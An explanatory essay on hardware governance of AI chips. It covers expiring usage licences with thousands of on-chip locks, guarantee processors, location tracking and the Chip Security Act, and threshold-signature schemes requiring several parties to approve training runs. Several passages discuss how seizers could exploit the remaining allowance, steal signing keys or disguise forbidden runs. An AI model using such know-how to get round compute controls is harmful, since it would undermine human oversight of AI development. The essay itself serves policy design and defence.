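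The rule relies mainly on paperwork and the threat of punishment. Suppliers must check that a data centre knows who its customers are and who owns them, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. BIS also says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. But an operator that lies about its customers can keep its chips running until somebody finds out, and losing a licence does not switch them off.

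## Coded locks on AI chips

A lock inside an AI chip could stop the chip from working, whereas the loss of an export licence cannot. Researchers have published designs for locks that, like the permissive action link on an American nuclear bomb, require a coded message from someone who may be in another country. A bomb's lock normally stays shut for the weapon's whole life, but a chip's lock would have to open every few days for as long as the chip was doing ordinary work.

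### An allowance that runs out

The obvious way to disable a stolen chip is to send it an "off" command, but a thief can block the command by keeping the chip offline in a shielded room. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the opposite: the chip stops by itself unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. The permission is a usage licence, a signed message that lets the chip perform a set amount of work. The lock would operate in six steps:

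1. When the chip powers on, its allowance is zero, and it cannot do useful work.
2. The lock generates a long random number, which the chip's owner or operator passes to whoever signs the licences.
3. If the signer agrees, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
4. The lock checks the signature. If it is valid, the lock adds a set amount to the allowance.
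5. Each operation that the lock permits takes one off the allowance.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the lock halts the part of the chip it controls until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an operator from saving one valid licence and using it for ever, because the lock accepts only a licence for the number it has just generated. Each number is 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Petrie imagines a million chips with a thousand locks each, and every lock receiving two licences a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 trillion licences, so the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of what looks like an arithmetic slip, but it makes no practical difference.)

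The signature relies on public-key cryptography. The signer keeps a private key that can make signatures, and the chip contains a matching public key that can only check them. Someone who took the chip apart and read everything in it would therefore find nothing that could produce a licence, whereas an ordinary combination lock has to contain its own combination in some form.

Resetting the allowance at power-on also makes a seizure harder. A host that took over a data centre would lose the remaining allowance if the power failed or if it unplugged the chips to move them. An honest operator would also lose its allowance in a blackout. If the network was down too, the site would stay idle until somebody found another way to deliver new licences.

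### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie earlier proposed putting the licence check in firmware, the software built into a device to control its hardware, and using security features that chips already have. This would be the quickest kind of lock to introduce, but he thinks a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by attacking a single weak point.

His newer design puts thousands of small locks in each chip. Each lock has its own random number and allowance, and controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. If even a few of these parts stop, the chip's results will be wrong. An attacker, who needs to succeed only once against most computer security, would therefore have to get around thousands of locks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them.

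The locks would take up little space on the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Petrie would also build some of the locks with other kinds of cryptography, or with none, so that a mathematical breakthrough or a powerful quantum computer could not be used to open all of them.

### What a seizer could do with the remaining allowance

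A seized chip with this kind of lock can keep working until it uses up its licence's allowance. The owner therefore has to decide how much work each licence should permit.

Suppose a host seizes 100,000 chips just after they receive new licences. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A licence that lasts a day therefore lets the host perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and one that lasts a week allows about 2.4 × 10^25.

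The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Before the chips stopped, the host could do slightly more computing than that under weekly licences, or about a sixth of the GPT-4 amount under daily ones. The table also includes a cluster of 500,000 chips, about the size of a one-gigawatt site.

| Licence period | Operations left to a seizer of 100,000 chips | Compared with GPT-4 | 500,000 chips compared with GPT-4 |
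|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 17% | 86% |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 times | 26 times |

These figures assume that each licence covers only the work the owner expects. If the owner allowed for chips running at full speed all week, a week's licence would permit 6 × 10^25 operations, enough for two and a half weeks at the normal rate. The owner could not wait for the licences to expire, because the allowance falls only as the chips do work. The signer would also have to track the licences it issued, since a host planning a seizure might try to collect extra ones beforehand.

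GPT-4 is well behind the best models of 2026, so a week of computing on 100,000 chips would probably not let a host catch up with the leading developers. A host that also obtained a finished model's weights would be in a much better position, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If a model used a trillion weights per token, a day's allowance on 100,000 chips would be enough for more than a trillion tokens. Short licences therefore protect better against new training than against the use of stolen weights.

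Very short licences would make the data centre depend on constant contact with the signer. When American generals raised a similar objection to coded locks in 1962, Jerome Wiesner could reply that a unit that had lost contact had no authority to fire anyway. That reply does not work for a data centre, which is supposed to keep serving customers when a cable breaks. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a five-day licence for 100,000 chips would let whoever seized them do 86% of the computing used to train GPT-4.

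The owner could reduce this problem by setting different licence periods for different sites. A site with 1,000 chips serving hospitals could have a 30-day licence, and someone who seized the site would get only about 5% of the computing used to train GPT-4 before the licence expired. Only the largest clusters would need very short licences, and they are also the most likely to have staff on duty and several network connections.

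### A second processor that checks the work

The off-switch limits how much work a chip does but not what kind. If a host's ministries have valid licences for ordinary AI services, they could use the same allowance to train a model that the agreement forbids.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to deal with this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes an AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor" beside it. The processor could produce evidence of what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it did next. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the equipment from anyone trying to get around the rules.

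In the simplest case, the guarantee processor would hold a list of approved models, and the chip would run a job only if the model's weights matched one on the list. The ministries could then answer citizens' questions with an approved model but could not load a different one. A limit on the size of a training run would be harder to enforce because each chip handles only part of the run. The guarantee processors would have to share trustworthy records of their work and add them up, and someone would have to write a rule to distinguish one large run from many small ones.

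The design is called flexible because its rules could change as AI changed. This is useful because a fixed limit on training might soon be too strict or too loose. But whoever could update the rules could also use an update to restrict a host's ordinary work, so the update procedure would need as much protection as the lock itself.

Rival governments would also have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough, because companies design them to resist less determined attackers and rush them to market. They see more promise in open-source designs, which anyone can inspect, and in a new design that governments develop together, justifying each choice. Even an open design might contain a weakness too subtle for reviewers to notice. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two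 encryption standards.

If two blocs could not agree on one design, each could build its own guarantee processor and every device could contain both. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could secretly permit forbidden work, as long as its rival's processor worked properly. A third country could rely on the device too, unless it thought the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie think a second processor would be tolerable if it raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

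But this would protect users only against secret permission. Either bloc could stop a chip by building a processor designed to disagree. This would work much like the two keys for a Thor missile, except that the Thor keys mattered only in a war, while these processors could interrupt work on any day.

### What exists and what remains on paper

Nvidia says its chips have no built-in remote shut-off. It has software that helps customers show where their chips are, and says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The table compares the software with the proposed locks.

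| Mechanism | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Verifies a chip's identity and location | In use since 2025 |
| Licence check in firmware | Stops a chip that has no valid licence | Proposed, using security hardware already in chips |
| Embedded off-switch | Does the same with thousands of locks in each chip | Proposed in 2025; Petrie reports no prototype |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Checks work against rules and produces evidence of it | Proposed; some of the parts exist in commercial products |

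Petrie bases his cost estimate on circuits that other engineers have already designed. But even if a small circuit works by itself, fitting 10,000 copies of it into a fast AI chip may be much harder. He acknowledges that the locks could complicate the chip's layout and that leading chip designers would have to do considerable work to include them.

New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and the old chips stay in use after that. This might matter less because the stock of computing power is growing so fast. Emberson and Owen, whom Petrie cites, estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is doubling every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the older unlocked chips would account for about an eighth of the total after 30 months. But a host with 500,000 unlocked chips would still have them, and the owner would have to replace them or accept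 the risk.

### When a state has the chips

A host government that seizes a data centre can openly put its best engineers to work on the locks. It might also have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and its intelligence agencies might know of weaknesses in the cryptography that nobody else has found. Petrie's main concern is a secret private project with about a billion dollars that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips without being noticed. He treats designing locks to withstand a state as a more ambitious goal.

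Petrie examines possible attacks and suggests a defence against each, but he reports no physical tests. Aarne and Petrie consider physical tamper protection less scientifically established than cryptography and harder to prove correct. So there is no good basis yet for saying that either design would keep a capable state out for a week, a year or permanently. Outsiders know little more about modern permissive action links, but the American government can test them.

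The number of chips should help the owner, because a large training run needs thousands of unlocked chips, whereas someone who seizes a bomb has to defeat only one lock. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a specialised workshop needed one day to unlock each chip. Fifty workshops would need 200 days to unlock 10,000 chips, and matching the computing used for GPT-4 would then take those chips about eight more weeks. The owner would have most of a year to negotiate or impose sanctions. The delay could be much shorter if the host only wanted to run a stolen model, which might need just a few dozen chips.

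This advantage disappears if the attacker finds one weakness that works on every chip, such as a flaw in the shared design or a stolen signing key. Unlocking 10,000 chips might then take little more effort than unlocking one. Using different keys for different batches would limit the damage from a stolen key, but not from a flaw common to all the batches.

A lock on AI chips also doesn't need to hold for as long as a lock on a bomb. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a lock that lasted three years would protect much of their value. The owner could also refuse new licences without destroying anything. If the dispute ended, the signer could issue licences again and the chips would resume work, whereas a nuclear weapon that custodians have disabled may have to go back to a factory.

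### Accidental shut-off

A lock that stops a chip from running without permission will sometimes block legitimate work. The signer's office might make a mistake, the network might fail, or the locks might be faulty. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would be permanently useless.

Putting thousands of locks on each chip makes small faults more serious. Suppose each lock has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly halting its chip in a given week. With 10,000 locks per chip, about 1% of chips would halt each week, or roughly 1,000 at a site with 100,000. A large training run might stop repeatedly, since the chips depend on one another's results. Engineers could let a chip keep running when a few locks failed, but an attacker would then have fewer locks to defeat.

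Petrie replies that chipmakers already combine many separately designed circuits in one chip and know how to test them for flaws. He would keep encrypted copies of the signing key in several places. These are reasonable answers to faults and accidents, but they would not help a customer whom the signer deliberately refused a licence. That customer would also be worse off than one whose account had been closed, because wiping the machines would not make them work again.

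An agreement could soften this by letting essential services run for longer after a dispute began. The long licences for small sites would partly achieve this. But the host would have to keep those services on separate chips, or the grace period would also apply to whatever else was running on them.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia has opposed built-in shut-off more publicly than anyone else in the industry. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

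Reber mainly argued that any built-in control would eventually help hackers. He compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 and that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and many users did not trust it. He argued that a kill switch would likewise create a single point where an enemy could attack systems around the world, including medical scanners and air traffic control.

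The comparison with the Clipper Chip only partly fits the off-switch. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to private communications, but signing usage licences would not let the signer read a customer's data. Petrie's design would also be open to inspection, and buyers could take apart a sample of chips to look for hidden changes. Some risk to data remains because the chip has to send its random numbers out of the building. The operator of an isolated network might reasonably worry that the same messages were carrying out something else.

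Reber's concern about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Thousands of locks would remove the single point of failure from the chip, but the signing key would become a new one. An attacker who stole the key could license any chip that accepted it, and one who disrupted the signer's office for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it. Dividing the key among several parties would make theft harder but would also create more ways for signing to fail.

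A narrow programme would not cover most of Reber's examples. Petrie's proposal is for AI accelerators, which a government could treat differently from the processors in scanners and game consoles. Limiting the locks to accelerators would avoid putting them in all of Nvidia's products, but it would not protect every essential system, because hospitals may still rely on AI services in large data centres.

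Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because its foreign customers might prefer a competitor's unlocked chips. Its technical argument may still be right, and the company knows better than most what can go wrong when it adds a new circuit to chips it ships worldwide.

### Distrust among foreign buyers

Some foreign governments already suspect that American chips contain hidden controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed. Installing a lock openly would end the argument over whether one exists, but it would also confirm that an outsider could stop the chips.

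Technical review could show that a lock did only what its designers claimed, but not that the signer would treat the host fairly. A government that worries about American sanctions would have good reason to dislike even a lock with no flaws or hidden features, because the lock would take away the host's ability to keep using the chips after a quarrel.

The host might accept coded locks in exchange for more or better chips. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested a similar bargain for chip security measures in general, which it said could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more partners. For a Gulf state planning several gigawatts of data centres, that might be worth some loss of control. A country that could buy good unlocked chips elsewhere would have much less reason to agree.

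### The Chip Security Act

The American government is closer to requiring chip tracking than chip locks. Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

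On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the requirement in the final defence bill. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the requirement will probably become law, but it is not yet in force.

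The most detailed recent text is an amendment to the defence bill that Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. It could be hardware or software, but the definition also includes regular inspections and confirmation by a reliable American company that all the chips are accounted for.

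An early press report, reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, said the original bill left room for remote kill switches. But Huizenga's June text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or location checks that need hardware changes. The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

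The June text does not forbid a kill switch. Within two years of enactment, the department would have to study stronger measures, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and it could later require some of them. A future administration might try to use this power to introduce locks, though chipmakers would surely point to the passage on kill switches. The study would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with the chips on a large scale. If the department published that estimate, outsiders would have better evidence about chip security than they have now.

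### Why checking location does not control use

Nvidia began moving towards mandatory tracking before Congress required it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Eastland, Nvidia had earlier joined an industry group in arguing that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The company has not said what will happen to customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

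World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes Fleet Intelligence as a small program on the customer's servers, not a tracking device or remote switch in the chip. The program collects data on the chips and servers and sends it to an online service run by Nvidia. Customers can use the results to satisfy American government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to judge whether chips are in an approved place.

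The time a chip takes to reply to a known server can show that the chip is nearby, because signals cannot exceed a certain speed. In optical fibre they travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A dishonest operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check also has to confirm that the reply comes from the right chip and not another computer nearby.

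This check is useful against smuggling. If somebody bought chips for Malaysia and moved them to China, the chips might fail it, and the American government could investigate. A failed check would give the government a reason to punish the people responsible or refuse them more chips, but it would not stop the chips from working.

Checking the chips' location would be much less useful if Malaysia itself took over a data centre, or if a ministry used its approved chips to train a forbidden model, because the chips would still be in Malaysia. Similarly, a count of the bombs at Volkel would be the same whether American or Dutch troops held the vaults.

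A confirmation from an American company that it still controlled the chips would come closer to detecting a seizure, because the company could not honestly confirm this after losing control. But the company would already know about the seizure from its engineers losing access to the building or the administrator accounts. The owner would then need a way to stop the chips, which a location check does not provide.

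## Training runs that need the consent of several parties

A lock on an AI chip gives a lot of power to whoever can sign its licences. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues suggested dividing that power, so that a risky training run could begin only if several parties approved it. They called this distributing control over a metaphorical "start switch".

### The proposal and its precedent

Under this proposal, a chip would start a job only after every required party had digitally signed it. The parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They would vote on the riskiest training runs and perhaps on some inference jobs. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought only extreme circumstances might justify it.

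Permissive action links have been cited as a precedent for training runs that need the consent of several parties, and described as locks that need several authorised people to open. The comparison is a little misleading because the two custodians who shared a lock's code both worked for the United States, so no second government had a say. The Thor missile is a closer precedent because it had both a British and an American key.

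Sastry and colleagues also worried about the power that a veto gives each signatory. They noted that well-meant rules giving many people a veto have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the purpose of those rules. A government with a veto might also refuse to sign until it received a share of the model or help in an unrelated dispute.

Later work has added voting rules and a list of unsolved problems, but no one has built a prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and gives multiparty control the lowest of four feasibility ratings. It is unclear who would choose the parties, how they would manage their keys, how much delay they would cause, and what would happen if one of them did not reply.

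It is hard to decide how to treat a party that does not respond. Counting silence as refusal lets one absent official hold up a run, while counting it as consent lets anyone who can cut a party's communications obtain that party's consent. Counting silence as consent would work like the American promises to consult Britain, under which bombers could still attack if the president never telephoned.

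### How a threshold signature works

The simplest way to require several parties' consent is to give each its own key and have the chip check for several signatures. With a threshold signature, the chip checks only one signature, which any k of the n key-holders can produce together but no smaller group can.

The method works because two points fix a straight line. If the secret is the number 7, the designers draw a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, reaching 10, 13 and 16. They give the 10 to the owner, the 13 to the host and the 16 to an international body, and tell each party which step its number belongs to. Any two parties can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point could start at any height. To require three of five parties, the designers use a curve that takes three points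 to fix.

Knowing half of a lock's code made the rest much easier to guess, but the holder of one share is no closer to the secret than a stranger. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which keeps a share from giving anything away.)

In a threshold signature scheme, each party uses its share of a secret key to make part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts. The parties never reassemble the key, because whoever did so could keep a copy. They must also create the shares jointly, since a party that made the whole key and handed out pieces could sign alone. The chipmaker must install the matching public key and no other.

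A valid signature shows that enough holders took part, but not what they thought they were approving. The usage licences described earlier limit only how much work a chip does. To approve a particular run, the holders would have to sign a digital fingerprint of its code and data, which changes if anyone alters the files. The chip would then need something like a guarantee processor to check that it was running those files.

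### One key, two of two and two of three

Suppose each holder has a 0.1 probability of withholding consent from a legitimate run (because it disagrees, makes a mistake or cannot be reached) and a 0.05 probability of being controlled by someone who wants to misuse the chips. Assume for now that the holders' failures are independent. The numbers are invented, but they let us compare the arrangements.

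| Signatures needed | Probability that a legitimate run is blocked | Probability that misuse can be authorised |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Two of two: host and owner | 0.19 | 0.0025 |
| Two of three: host, owner and international body | 0.028 | 0.00725 |
| Three of three | 0.271 | 0.000125 |

If each holder independently has a 0.9 probability of consenting to a legitimate run and a 0.05 probability of being controlled by someone who would misuse the compute, the results depend on how many holders must consent. When both of two holders must consent, a legitimate run goes ahead with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and misuse, which requires control of both, has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. When two of three must consent, a legitimate run is blocked only if at least two withhold consent, which has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028. Misuse then requires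 control of at least two holders, which has probability 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00725.

Requiring consent from two of three parties makes both misuse and blocked runs less likely than requiring it from only one. Compared with requiring consent from both of two parties, it makes misuse nearly three times as likely but reduces the chance of a blocked run by a factor of almost seven.

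However, it also takes away both vetoes. The owner and the international body could approve a run that the host had refused to allow, and the host and the body could approve one on the owner's chips against the owner's will. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block decisions alone, because the others might otherwise agree on rules that slowed down the chips those states relied on. (They put the number needed at n − k, but it is one more than that, since the other parties would still have k votes.)

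The host can also block a run that the other holders have approved, because it controls the power supply. If a host that lost the vote always cut the power, a run would need the consent of the host and at least one other holder. The probability of blocking a legitimate run would then be 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109, slightly higher than with a single key. Requiring two of three signatures therefore makes runs more reliable only if the host accepts being outvoted.

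### Allies that fail together

The assumption that the holders are independent is optimistic, especially for allies. Allied governments share intelligence, buy from the same suppliers and often depend on the same powerful partner. If the owner is an American company and the international body relies on American money, Washington could pressure two of the three holders at once. If all three used the same signing software, a flaw in it could expose every share.

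Suppose an event with probability 0.01 would put all the holders under the same control, while each holder's total probability of being captured stays at 0.05. The probability of misuse then rises from 0.0025 to about 0.012 under two of two, and from 0.00725 to about 0.015 under two of three. Most of this probability comes from the shared event, and adding holders would not reduce that part. If the holders always acted as one, every arrangement in the table would perform exactly like a single key.

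Parties whose consent is required can all make the same honest mistake. In 1962 Kennedy feared that American and Turkish officers under the same attack would both wrongly conclude that a general war had begun. Signatories who relied on the same report about a model's safety could all approve a dangerous run.

Rival parties are less likely to come under the same control, but more likely to refuse consent. If one of two parties refused half of legitimate runs and the other independently refused a tenth, together they would block 55%.

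### Starting a run and stopping one

Refusing to start a training run usually leads to delays and lost money. Stopping a service that hospitals already use could do much more harm, so it makes sense to have different rules for the two.

Usage licences make joint consent difficult because they expire. If the parties have to renew a run's licence every week, they can also stop the run in any week. Suppose each party has a 1% chance of withholding its signature in a given week. A 13-week run that needed both host and owner to sign would have a 23% chance of being interrupted, while one that needed any two of three parties would have a chance of about 0.4%.

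The holders could instead sign once for the whole run and tie the licence to the run's code and data. A host that seized the site could then finish that run but not start a different one. The holders would need a separate way to pause the run if something went wrong.

Aarne and Petrie propose chips that would enforce rules set by a small group of major states or blocs. Every member would have to sign any new rules, which would expire after, say, three months so that nobody could keep using an old version. If the members could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, which would prevent any single member from blocking everyone's use of their chips.

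But a few members could abuse the extension by secretly keeping the old rules in force at some of their own data centres after everyone had agreed to stricter ones. Chips could report which rules they were using, but a government could say that the chips that failed to report had been lost in transit.

For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of them refused. With three states and the probabilities used above, the probability of blocking legitimate work would be only 0.001, but the probability that misuse could be authorised would be about 0.14. That might be acceptable for a hospital running an approved model, but it would be far too lax for starting a frontier training run.

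Unanimity can make a system strict or lax, depending on what needs approval. If all the holders must approve each run, the most cautious one sets the limit, whereas requiring them all to approve each new restriction lets the most risk-tolerant one set it.

### Who would hold the keys

Three proposals are more specific about which governments or bodies would have control. Aarne and Petrie would put guarantee processors on AI chips and let major states agree on the rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if they followed international safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental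 task.

| Proposal | Who holds the chips | Who signs | Who can refuse | What happens if a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | Their ordinary owners | Major states or blocs sign the rules | Any of them can block new rules | Its existing chips remain bound by the rules |
| Belfield | Companies in countries that follow the safety rules | "All parties" to a large run, left unnamed | Any of those parties; exporting states can also refuse to supply chips | Exporters stop sending it advanced chips |
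| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Companies and governments, at declared sites | American and Chinese inspectors | Either country's inspectors; a technical body can also pause a run | It loses the right to hold large numbers of AI chips |

The main sanction in Belfield's plan is cutting off the supply of chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, would check whether countries were following the rules. A handful of states that control the supply chain, including the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, would refuse to export to countries that failed the check. Belfield adds multiparty control in a later phase, as one of several features that exporters could require in the chips. He describes it as "akin to distributing a veto". He acknowledges that large importers such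 as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the restrictions.

The draft treaty relies on people at the site more than on cryptography. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be physically present and give written approval for any training run of more than 10^22 operations. Stopping a run would be easier than starting one, because a separate technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

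The head of that body could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

With specific exceptions, the draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The inspectors would therefore almost never approve a frontier model. They would mostly approve medium-sized runs, whereas Sastry and colleagues had in mind shared control of frontier training.

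None of the three proposals gives a state a key to training runs just for hosting the data centre. If the United Arab Emirates hosted a run, the draft treaty would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors but not from the Emirates. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key as a bloc. They also discuss a licence from the government of the country where a chip is used. This would give the host its own key, but the government could then switch off individual users, including its political opponents.

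### When a party leaves

If there are two parties and both must sign, a party that leaves can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If any two of three parties can sign, the remaining two can carry on and create new shares of the signing key with a replacement. The departing holder's old share would not work with the new ones, but it might still work with another old share, so the remaining holders would have to destroy their old shares.

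A host that withdrew would also keep the building. The draft treaty relies mainly on inspectors at first, so a host that expelled them might have working chips without locks. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 83 minutes. The other parties might therefore have very little time to react after the host broke the treaty's limit, although training a model better than anyone else's would take much longer.

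Arms control treaties usually try to provide more warning of a withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the START treaty of 1991, which let the United States or the Soviet Union withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. But a state can stop cooperating without formally leaving. Russia suspended its participation in START's successor, New START, and accused the United States of breaking it.

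A state might also join the treaty in order to build factories for AI chips and then withdraw. The website If Anyone Builds It describes this risk in its notes on a version of the draft treaty. Because of the risk, that version restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, which last only a few years.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival powers would stay in an agreement. Suppose each power values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the current balance of power and losing at nothing. Suppose also that whoever leaves first has a 75% chance of winning. If losing were the only risk, leaving would be worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times as much as staying. If the race also had more than about an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe for both powers, staying would be better. The result depends heavily on whether leaders believe the danger of catastrophe is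 real and on how quickly they would notice that the other side had left.

Built-in locks may make an agreement less stable in one respect. A state that secretly learned to break the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign any rule change that would free its rivals, who would have to break their own locks to catch up. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on verification might hold better, since each side could respond immediately if the other cheated.

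### What signatories can find out

A party's signature is of little use if the party cannot tell what it is approving. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes between measuring how much compute a job uses, identifying what kind of job it is, and checking details of the model or its training data.

Measuring one declared job is fairly straightforward if the chips can produce trustworthy records. The signatories also need to know that nobody is running an undeclared job elsewhere on the site. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which the data centre records all its work, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. The accounting must be very precise. If inspectors could account for 99% of a week's work on 100,000 chips, the other 1% would amount to about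 2.4 × 10^23 operations. That is 24 times the level at which the draft treaty requires approval, and after five weeks the unexplained total would exceed the treaty's upper limit.

A developer could also stay below a limit by training an existing model further or by training a small model to copy a large one. The draft treaty partly deals with this by setting a stricter limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models.

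Recognising the type of work is harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but this was in cloud data centres where the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against users who try to disguise their work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model. Developers have already built a limited version of this. The chips would also have to start up with approved software, so that an operator could not hide a job by leaving out its certificate. The signatories could then check that a finished run matched the files they had approved.

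Somebody has to examine the code and data before approving a run, but the developer may want to keep them secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help, because they can show that a statement about a run is true without revealing anything else about it. According to Ansari, these proofs are still too inefficient for large training runs. Confidential computing could let the parties run only code they had all approved while hiding each party's data from the others, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that existing versions did not yet work across many AI chips at once.

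The draft treaty is more intrusive. It would require developers to give the technical body supervised access to all their training code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they would remember some of what they read. The draft limits the loss of secrets by allowing monitored runs to use only methods on a common list, so the code should contain little that is new. That suits a treaty meant to halt progress, but in a commercial race the same procedure would reveal a company's best new ideas to a rival government.

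Inspectors might also have too much to read. A site with 100,000 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about four minutes, so it could start hundreds of runs a day that needed approval. Inspectors would probably have to approve whole categories of routine work, which would make it easier to disguise a forbidden run as routine.

Even a signatory that read everything would not know exactly what the finished model could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, and so sets its limits by the number of operations. Everyone involved with Thor, by contrast, knew roughly what the warhead would do. Approval at the start of a training run can only be provisional, and the signatories need to test the model as it develops. The draft treaty would let the technical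 body request copies of the model during training, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

Approving the training also gives the signatories no control over how people use the model afterwards, unless the agreement covers inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run them on unlocked chips elsewhere without the signatories' approval.
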